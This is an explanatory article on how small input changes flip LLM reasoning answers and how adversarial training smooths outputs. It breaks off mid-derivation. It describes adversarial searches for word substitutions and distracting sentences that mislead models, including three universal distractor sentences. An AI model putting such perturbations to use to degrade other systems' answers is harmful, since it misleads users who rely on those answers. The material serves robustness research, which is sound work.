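# Adversarial training for consistent reasoning under small input changes

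## What is a small input change, and what is a consistent answer?

A large language model can solve a problem and then fail it after someone changes a name, writes a number in another format or adds an irrelevant sentence. One remedy is adversarial training, which searches for the small changes that disrupt the current model most and trains the model to respond to the changed text as it does to the original.

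Not every small change should leave the answer alone. Here is one grade-school exercise in four versions:

| Version | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys 6 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 8 pencils. Maya gives 10 pencils to a friend. How many pencils does Maya have left? | 38 |
| Renamed character | Ingrid buys 6 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 8 pencils. Ingrid gives 10 pencils to a friend. How many pencils does Ingrid have left? | 38 |
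| Irrelevant sentence | Maya buys 6 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 8 pencils. Five of the pencils are a little shorter than the rest. Maya gives 10 pencils to a friend. How many pencils does Maya have left? | 38 |
| Changed quantity | Maya buys 6 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 9 pencils. Maya gives 10 pencils to a friend. How many pencils does Maya have left? | 44 |

Any change to a model's input is a perturbation. Renaming Maya and mentioning the short pencils are meaning-preserving perturbations, because the correct answer stays at 38. Replacing 8 with 9 alters only one character, fewer than either of the other edits, but it changes the correct answer to 44.

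The short pencils are modeled on a problem in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), in which a boy picks 190 kiwis over three days and five of them are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. *GSM-Symbolic* also turned 100 exercises from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school problems, into templates and filled each one fifty times with new names and numbers. Changing the names preserves the answer, but changing the numbers does not, so a fall in accuracy with new numbers shows that a model has trouble applying a procedure to other values, which is a different fault from giving two answers to one question.

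Researchers group perturbations into types, such as typos, paraphrases, added distracting text, and changes in number format. For example, *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) changes "60%" to "60 percent".

### From text to an answer

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector of numbers called an embedding. From these vectors it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, or decoding at "temperature zero".

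Many models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A short example is "6 × 8 = 48, and 48 − 10 = 38." Each step becomes input for the steps after it, so one different token early on can change the result. "The model's answer" is therefore shorthand for a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt, such as 38 with probability 0.9 and 33 with probability 0.1.

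Developers change that distribution by training the model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which makes the answers in those examples more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example solutions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how a program checks whether the final number equals the known answer, or whether code passes its tests, and returns a reward of one or zero. The model attempts the problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, points out that this method checks the result but not the steps that led to it. The reward also covers only the wording the model was given, so a model can earn it on the problem about Maya's pencils and still subtract the short ones when someone mentions them.

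### Being right and being consistent

Consistency means giving the same answer to inputs that mean the same, whether or not the answer is right. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed problems that a model answers correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still answers correctly under the worst perturbation tested. Three imaginary models, given the three versions whose answer is 38, come apart like this:

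| Model | Original | Renamed | Irrelevant sentence | Consistent | Right on the original (clean) | Right on all three (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 38 | 38 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 38 | 38 | 33 | no | yes | no |
| C | 58 | 58 | 58 | yes | no | no |

Model C adds the ten pencils every time instead of subtracting them. Real models can also be consistently wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 200 medical exam questions in five prompt styles, and on 77 of them (38.5%) the model chose the same wrong option all five times. *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) states that accuracy implies consistency, but not the reverse. The implication holds only for the stricter kind of accuracy, since Model B has a perfect clean score on this problem and is still inconsistent.

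The survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to include using language similarly in similar settings and avoiding contradictions, and finds no standard way to assess it. Even the narrow sense doesn't specify what counts as the same answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring that rejected correct answers in unexpected words. When a language model judged the answers instead, the variation shrank substantially. Such scoring errors are less likely in arithmetic but still possible. One common scoring program looks for a set closing phrase and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the response, so it would read "Maya has 38 left out of 48" as 48.

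### Average case, worst case and distance

Suppose $P_i$ contains problem $i$ and all the meaning-preserving perturbations of it that someone has tested, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $f(x)$ is the model's answer to input $x$. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals one if the statement inside holds and zero otherwise. Over $N$ problems,

$$\text{average-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{x \in P_i}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y_i], \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{x \in P_i}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y_i].$$

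The average score measures how well a model does on a random wording, and the minimum measures how well it does on the worst one, which a user might happen on or an opponent might look for. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports both kinds of score for the OpenAI models Codex and GPT-3.5. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into 100 easy problems to make 58,052 test items. Of the problems the models had solved in their original form with a basic prompt, fewer than one in five remained solved across all the added sentences.

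This test is severe because each problem has about 580 variants. A model that independently solved each variant with probability 0.99 would solve all 580 only 0.3% of the time. Real errors cluster on particular problems and sentences, so the actual drop in accuracy is smaller. But adding perturbations can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, so two robust accuracies are comparable only if the same search produced both.

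The worst-case change also needs a limit, called the perturbation budget, because an unlimited adversary could replace the whole problem. When the perturbation is a shift $\delta$ added to the embeddings, the budget is a bound on its norm, $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$. This bound makes the search convenient, but it does not guarantee that the input keeps its meaning.

The problem is clearest with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two candidate answers that differed only in the figure, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the question nearer to the correct answer in 54% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. These models compress a whole sentence into one vector for use in search, whereas adversarial training usually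 shifts the vectors of single tokens, so the result is a warning only by analogy. It is still relevant to the pencil problem, which depends on telling 8 from 9.

Wording can also change a lot without changing the meaning. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each user query and checked them by hand. Turning one wording into another took, on average, about 72 word edits per 100 words. No measure of the distance between two wordings can establish whether they mean the same thing, so researchers check meaning separately, by hand or with a second model as judge.

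### Measuring a change

The flip rate is the share of problems whose answer changes when the input is perturbed. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) counts every change of answer in this way. *Fragile Reasoning* counts only changes from right to wrong, which gives a smaller number for the same behaviour. Let $a$ be the share of answers that go from right to wrong, $b$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $c$ the share that go from one wrong answer to another. Then

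$$\text{flip rate} = a + b + c, \qquad \text{fall in accuracy} = a - b.$$

A model can therefore change many answers without losing accuracy. *perturber* (2026) tested small, accidental-looking edits on multiple-choice questions. Swapping in easily confused words changed around fifty answers on each model but left accuracy almost unchanged. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed their answers on about 19.5% of items, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT lost 8. The paper attributes this difference to Qwen moving more often from one wrong label to another. The totals alone would fit equally well if Qwen had corrected more wrong answers by luck.

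The best-to-worst gap is the difference in score between the most and least favourable wordings of the same task. Cao and colleagues scored eleven wordings of each query by how often a judge preferred the model's response to GPT-4's. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 54.86% with its best wording for every query and 9.38% with its worst, a gap of 45.48 points. They picked the best and worst wordings separately for each query, which can reveal variation that overall scores hide. If a model solves one problem only in the first of two wordings and another problem only in the second, each wording scores 50% overall and the gap between wordings is zero, even though the gap within each problem is 100 points. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared the two calculations on 11 datasets and found that choosing the best and worst wordings by overall score misses 54% of the per-problem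 gap on average. Sadrieh also reports variation on only the problems the model solves in at least one wording, because a problem it always fails would otherwise count as stable.

Flips and gaps register only the answer that comes out. Divergences compare the whole distributions. For answer distributions $P$ (original prompt) and $Q$ (perturbed prompt), the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{a}P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

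It is zero when the distributions match. It depends on the order of the two, and it becomes infinite if $Q$ rules out an answer that $P$ allows. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers the original pencil problem with 38 with probability 0.9 and 33 with probability 0.1, and adding the irrelevant sentence changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.33, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.45, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.09. Comparing only the most probable answers would miss this change, because 38 is the most probable answer in both cases. In training, such a divergence can serve as a consistency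 loss, which penalizes the model for responding differently to the original and perturbed inputs.

### How much change is only noise

Sampling makes answers vary even when the prompt does not. Take a model that solves the pencil problem with probability $p$ on each sample, and run the identical prompt twice. One run is right and the other wrong with probability

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.9$ this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and nobody has perturbed anything. A tester who drew one answer to Maya's problem and one to Ingrid's, and saw correctness change in 18% of such pairs, would have no evidence that names matter. If the new name really lowered the probability of success to 0.6, the pair would differ 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, 24 points above the baseline. (Counting only changes from right to wrong halves the baseline, to 9%.)

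Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and found that in comparisons between models it typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Its share of the variance depends heavily on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling from one model explained 34% of the variance in the number of ideas per response, and the prompt explained 4%. For the originality of the ideas, sampling explained 11% and the prompt explained 36%.

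Overall accuracy does not reveal the baseline. A model that always solves nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth is 90% accurate, but its baseline is zero. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, withdrew one of its own arguments because the argument assumed that chance changes were spread evenly over all prompts. Results rarely change on prompts that a model almost always or almost never solves. The reliable way to measure the baseline is to rerun the original prompts and count how many results change.

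Testers can also reduce the noise. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) counts a flip only when the most common answer over several samples changes. With a majority of five samples, the 18% in the example falls to about 1.7%. Greedy decoding nearly removes the noise between reruns. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a trivial edit can change which one the model picks, and that flip looks as large as one that reflects a real change in the distribution.

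Best-to-worst gaps need a baseline even more, because they compare extremes. Suppose the same 90% model answers each problem once in each of eleven wordings, and the wording makes no difference to it. It will give at least one right and one wrong answer on 69% of problems, so the expected gap from chance alone is 69 points. Cao and colleagues used graded scores rather than right-or-wrong marks, so this figure does not apply to their 45-point gap, though chance widens any such gap. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) calculated the effect for a search over 36 prompts. On one benchmark, the best prompt raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 0.019, less than the 0.027 expected by chance for the best of 36. On another, the gain was 2.7 times the chance level.

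Similar scrutiny has weakened the best-known result on problems with changed names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported falls in accuracy across 25 models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of them with a statistical model that allows each problem template its own difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8. The new variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for significance in half of those 8. With only 100 original problems, a true fall of a few points can easily miss significance, so the other 12 models may still be fragile. The scores Mirzadeh and colleagues reported cannot show whether they are, because those scores also reflect chance and harder arithmetic.

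## How often do small changes alter an answer, and why do they grow during reasoning?

The rate depends on the model, on the kind of change and on whether the tester fixed the change in advance or kept trying changes until one worked. The researchers behind *Fragile Reasoning* fixed theirs in advance. They took 677 GSM8K problems, replaced the characters' names in 341 and rewrote the number formats in the other 336, for example by replacing a dollar sign with the word "dollars". Three small open models, released in 2023 and 2024, then solved both versions with greedy decoding. The flip rates count only changes from right to wrong, as a share of all pairs:

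| Model | New names | New number format | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

Mistral's 63.1% is suspiciously high for a change that only replaces a symbol with a word. It implies that the model solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the reformatted versions. Rigid scoring may account for part of this difference, if spelled-out units in the prompt led the model to spell them out in its answers.

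### Searching for a change that works

*MSCR* (2025) searches for a word replacement that makes a model answer a problem incorrectly. For each word in the problem, it collects possible replacements from the model's own embeddings, the dictionary WordNet, and BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. It tries them one at a time until the model gives a wrong answer or the candidates run out. With these replacements, twelve open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters lost 18.8 to 49.9 points of accuracy on GSM8K and 12.6 to 35.4 points on the harder MATH500.

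These losses reflect both sensitivity to wording and random sampling errors. The models sampled at temperature 0.6, so any attempt could fail by chance. Over thirty attempts, a model that is 99% reliable under any wording has a 26% chance of failing at least once. Some replacements may also change the problem itself, since the initial candidates can include antonyms. A second language model checked the answers to the edited problems, but the results for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o give reason to suspect that it missed some of these changes. Both models received the edits that had worked against Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma had lost 20.3 points on GSM8K, and o3, a much stronger reasoner, lost 15.9. Shared weaknesses could explain why so much of the loss carried over, but so could edits that changed the correct answer.

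Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any problem. They used GPT-4o to generate additions and tested them on DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The additions misled V3 on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of those altered problems also misled R1. Human reviewers found that only 60% of these 114 still meant the same as the original. The researchers then kept three sentences that don't depend on the problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

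R1 answered 1.5% of the original problems incorrectly. With the three added sentences, counting a problem as failed if any of them led to a wrong answer, the rate was 4.5%. But three independent tries at a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time even without an added sentence. The results for each sentence are more informative. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The sentence about cats left it unchanged, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. With 225 test problems, a 1.5% error rate is about three errors, so doubling it adds only about three more.

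### The strongest models

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones on 544 questions that people find easy. Each group of four questions contains an original and three variants with renamed objects, reordered clauses or a changed picture. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

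The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the 16-run measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores, 97.8% and 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%, and the weakest model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% and 18.6%. If Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try score would imply only $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, on the 16-run measure. It does better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model nearly always got wrong, and half from questions that it solved only sometimes.

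Some failures depend on the particular variant. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three questions together accounted for 11. The four scores in a group do not strictly measure consistency, because a variant may have a different correct answer. The questions are also harder for models than they look, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

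Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. On the 40 groups in mathematics and symbol manipulation, Astra scored 98.3% on the 16-run measure, equivalent to losing less than one group. This suggests that ordinary rewording of simple problems like Maya's is now mainly a difficulty for smaller and older models. Kelly and colleagues did not search for each model's worst wording, so an opponent who did might still find failures.

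### How one token changes an answer

Even a carefully measured flip leaves its cause open. As *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) points out, most studies cannot separate sensitivity to wording from gaps in knowledge, weak multi-step reasoning or trouble with distractors. The general route from a changed prompt to a changed answer is clearer, because it follows from the way models generate text. Here is the pencil problem again, with and without the sentence about five short pencils. The probabilities are invented:

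| Text written so far | Next token | Probability, original prompt | Probability, prompt with the short pencils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48. 48 − | 10 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 6 × 8 = 48. 48 − | 5 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 6 × 8 = 48. 48 − 5 = | 43 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6 × 8 = 48. 48 − 5 = 43. 43 − 10 = | 33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The extra sentence shifts the probabilities at the first subtraction, so under greedy decoding the model writes 10 after the original prompt and 5 after the longer one. The extra sentence hardly matters after that, because once the model has written "48 − 5", the most likely continuations are 43 and then 33 with either prompt. The later arithmetic is correct, but the answer is still wrong because of the mistake in the first subtraction.

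Changing a name doesn't add a number that the model could wrongly subtract, so its effect must be less direct. Let $s$ be the difference between the scores that the model gives to two candidate tokens. If no other token is likely, the first has probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose that replacing Maya with Ingrid lowers $s$ by 0.2. If $s$ was 4, the probability falls from 98.2% to 97.8% and the text stays the same. If $s$ was 0.1, it falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, and greedy decoding switches to the other token. A chain of several hundred tokens can contain many such near-ties. Most are harmless. For example, one chain has "Maya has 48" where the other has "there are 48", and both end at 38. But a few determine which quantity the model subtracts, and these can change the answer.

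Researchers have tried to describe how the difference grows in three ways: with a theorem, with measurements borrowed from chaos theory, and by tracing the computation inside the model.

### A bound on the fluctuation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat reasoning as a repeated calculation. The prompt is a vector $x$, the state of the reasoning after step $k$ is a vector $h_k$, and each step computes $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x)$, starting from $h_0 = 0$. They assume that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs:

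$$\lVert f(h,x)-f(h',x')\rVert \le \gamma\lVert h-h'\rVert + C\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Now shift the prompt by $\delta$. At each step, the difference inherited from the previous state shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$, if $\gamma$ is below 1, while the altered prompt adds up to $C\lVert\delta\rVert$ again. After $K$ steps, the difference $\varepsilon_K$ between the two states satisfies

$$\lVert\varepsilon_K\rVert \le \left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\gamma^K\right)\right)\lVert\delta\rVert ,$$

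where $A$ is the largest possible ratio of the difference after the first step to $\lVert\delta\rVert$. As $K$ grows, the bracket approaches $C/(1-\gamma)$. If the final answer survives any difference up to $R$, the theorem guarantees a stable answer in this limit for perturbations up to $R(1-\gamma)/C$.

The bound implies neither of Wang and colleagues' two conclusions, that more reasoning steps raise the perturbation a model can tolerate and that no number of steps removes the perturbation's effect. Both chains start from the same state, so the difference after the first step is at most $C\lVert\delta\rVert$, and $A$ cannot exceed $C$. With $C = 1$, $A = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the bracket is 1.5 for one step, 1.75 for two and 1.875 for three, and it climbs towards 2, so the guaranteed tolerance falls with each step. Proving the second conclusion would take a lower bound, because an upper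 bound above zero allows an effect to remain but doesn't require one. For example, a model that answers 38 to every prompt satisfies the inequality, and its answers never change.

The assumptions also fit the pencil example poorly. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 assumes that inherited differences shrink, and a smooth $f$ leaves out the abrupt switch from one token to another. Under a further theorem, the guaranteed tolerance shrinks as the prompt and state vectors get longer, but that theorem applies to linear self-attention, a single-layer simplification of the transformer (the architecture of current language models) that drops one of its nonlinear operations.

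These difficulties do not affect the experiments. The researchers gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same questions under many different prompts and measured how much the answers varied. The variation generally fell as reasoning chains grew longer, then levelled off in a test with up to 16 steps. Kelly and colleagues provide firmer evidence that more reasoning helps, because they varied the reasoning effort of one model on one set of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the 16-run measure rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Part of that gain came from higher overall accuracy.

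### Chaos as measurement and as analogy

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, yet tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If two paths begin a distance $d_0$ apart, their distance after time $t$ is roughly $d_0e^{\lambda t}$. Here $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 per token, a difference would grow about 2.7-fold every ten tokens.

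Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this growth in a small version of DeepSeek R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. They shifted a prompt's embeddings by tiny random amounts and generated answers with greedy decoding. In about nine out of ten pairs of runs, the two texts were identical at first, and the internal difference between them sometimes shrank. Then the model chose a different token in one run and the texts quickly diverged, the same fork as in the pencil example.

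An exponential curve fits the measured distances poorly, so the researchers also count the tokens until the first difference, which describes the behaviour better. "Chaos" is therefore partly an analogy, and the researchers use a table to match the prompt to the starting state and each new token to a step in time. The distances compare texts and internal states, not final answers, and two very different texts can both end with the answer 38.

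Their evidence is stronger when they calculate how individual parts of the network respond to very small changes. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, can both enlarge a difference. Normalization, which rescales the vectors, counteracts the growth. These calculations are exact for each part at the inputs tested, and a second model with 3.8 billion parameters gave similar results. They explain how a small shift can persist until the model reaches a near-tie, but not how often the resulting switch will make an answer wrong.

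### Tracing a flip through the layers

A model computes each token through a series of layers. *Fragile Reasoning* used the logit lens, which converts the internal state at any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token, to compare predictions for the original and perturbed problems. It recorded the first layer at which the top token differed and the share of later layers at which the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions grew. It also tried to undo 60 flips per model by patching, which overwrites the internal states at the changed tokens during the perturbed run with those from the original run.

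| Model | First differing layer (flipped / stable problems) | Share of later layers with growing divergence (flipped / stable) | Flips undone by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.1 / 11.6 | 0.616 / 0.545 | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0 / 14.7 | 0.548 / 0.511 | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 / 19.5 | 0.500 / 0.472 | 0 of 60 |

Predictions diverge earlier for flipped problems than for stable ones, and by Mistral's last layer the divergence is 9.9 times as large. The paper calls this cascading amplification, which is a strong term because the divergence doesn't grow consistently from layer to layer. In Qwen's flipped problems, it grows at only half of the later layers. When a flipped problem is compared with a stable one, the share of later layers where divergence grows is higher for the flipped problem 68% of the time in Mistral, 59% in Llama and 56% in Qwen. Chance would give 50%.

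Patching suggests that Llama's flips pass through a few identifiable places and that the other models' flips are spread more widely. The zero for Qwen is odd, however, because overwriting the changed tokens in the earliest layers should nearly restore the original prompt. The result may partly reflect how the method aligns two prompts of different lengths. Locating the failures also did not make them easy to repair. The researchers computed an average correction for each layer and added it during perturbed runs, but this fixed only 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's.

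All of this tracing follows a difference through the layers at the answer's position, so it doesn't test whether an early token changed the written reasoning that followed. The direct evidence for that comes from Jaca and colleagues' study of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Recovery through expressed doubt

A model can recover from a wrong step. In the pencil example, it could follow "48 − 5 = 43" with "Wait, short pencils are still pencils" and return to 38. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how often this happens in nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted each model's own correct chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and inserted material such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia.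 They then had the model continue eight times and counted a recovery if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases, though weaker after early interruptions and in the smallest model. The two strongest models kept more than 99% accuracy even after up to five consecutive wrong steps. The test conditions were favourable because all nine models had already solved every problem used. A disturbance in the chain also leaves the problem intact, so the model can go back to it. In the notation of the bound above, such a disturbance changes $h$ once but not $x$, and if $\gamma$ is below 1, its effect fades as $\gamma^K$. A changed prompt remains in the input at every step, so good recovery from errors in the chain does not guarantee stability when someone rewords the question.

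The models often recovered by expressing doubt. When a Wikipedia paragraph interrupted its algebra, one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to the problem. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt. The share jumped after most interruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, removed much of the hesitation from the reasoning. A second model rewrote the whole chain up to the chosen point while keeping its content, and only 7% of the rewritten sentences expressed doubt. The models then continued in the same assured style. This intervention lowered accuracy more consistently than any other, even though it introduced no error. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but the comparison alone cannot establish that, because the paraphrase replaced everything written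 so far while the other interventions affected a single step.

Another experiment better isolates the effect of doubt. The researchers added the word "Wait" after each intervention on a set of logic problems. For interventions inserted 10% of the way through the reasoning, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points after an unrelated train of thought, 3.0 points after a paraphrase, and 0.9 points after a wrong step. A prompt to reconsider thus helps much more when the reasoning has gone off topic than when it looks plausible.

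Recovery takes extra computation. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the chains by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. Paraphrasing shortened them by 22% to 62% in seven models but more than tripled their length in the other two. Changes to the prompt can also lengthen responses. The single-word edits in *MSCR* more than doubled the average length of Gemma 3 4B's responses on GSM8K. With the sentences that Rajeev and colleagues added, R1's responses were more than one and a half times their original length in 28% of cases, though rerunning the same prompt would also produce some of that variation.

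## How does adversarial training make a model's output smoother?

A model's output is smooth around an input if small perturbations of the input barely change the output. The output in the earlier near-tie was not smooth, because replacing Maya with Ingrid moved the scores of two tokens by only 0.2 but changed which token the model chose. Researchers developed adversarial training to prevent such jumps in image classifiers, whose inputs are already lists of numbers, and later applied it to the embeddings of language models.

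### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximization inside a minimization:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct label. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives $y$ a low probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training examples. The maximum is the inner search for the worst perturbation, and the minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs it finds. If the worst loss for an input is small, no perturbation within the budget can make the model answer incorrectly there, even one that no attacker has tried.

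That guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of change in the input that raises the loss fastest. The search takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, and if the step lands outside the budget, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves the result back to the nearest point inside it.

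A classifier with two input numbers is enough to follow one training step. Its weights are $w = (1, 4)$, its score is $s = w \cdot x$, and it gives the correct label the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The input is (0.60, 0.05). The budget lets each number move by up to 0.10, and the step size is 0.07. Both weights are positive, so lowering either number raises the loss:

| Stage | Input | Score | Probability of the correct label |
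|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.05) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| First step uphill | (0.53, −0.02) | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Second step uphill | (0.46, −0.09) | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Projection into the budget | (0.50, −0.05) | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Training then updates the weights as if (0.50, −0.05) were an ordinary example. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become (1.21, 3.98), whereas an update on the original input would have made them (1.19, 4.02). Adversarial training therefore reduces the classifier's reliance on the second input number, which ordinary training would have increased. That number strongly influences the score, but an opponent can reverse its sign because its value is smaller than the budget.

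Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbed input as an ordinary example. If the perturbation truly maximizes the loss, the gradient of the loss at that input with respect to the weights is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. To see how close PGD comes to that maximum, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, which suggests that more searches of this kind would not find much higher ones. The experiment does not rule out a rare point with a much higher loss that gradient-based search fails to reach.

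The best networks in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

### Penalizing a change of output

This objective rewards predicting the correct label under attack, which does not necessarily make the output smoother. In the two-number example, the update raised the probability of the correct label at the worst input from 0.57 to 0.60, but the largest score change the budget allowed also rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.52. The classifier became more robust because its score rose further above zero.

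Virtual adversarial training penalizes the change itself. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced it, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, developed it further. If $p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)$ is the model's distribution over answers, the penalty is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x+\delta)\big).$$

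The hat on the first $\theta$ means that training holds the output for the original input fixed and moves only the output for the perturbed input towards it. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it can use unlabelled data but cannot correct a wrong answer. Model C, which answered 58 to every version of the pencil problem, might incur no penalty. Training therefore adds the penalty to an ordinary loss on labelled examples.

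### Why a search finds what random noise misses

A cheaper method would add random noise to the input and penalize whatever change results. To compare the two, expand the divergence for a small $\delta$. It is zero when $\delta = 0$ and cannot be negative, so it has a minimum there and its first-order term vanishes. With natural logarithms, what remains is

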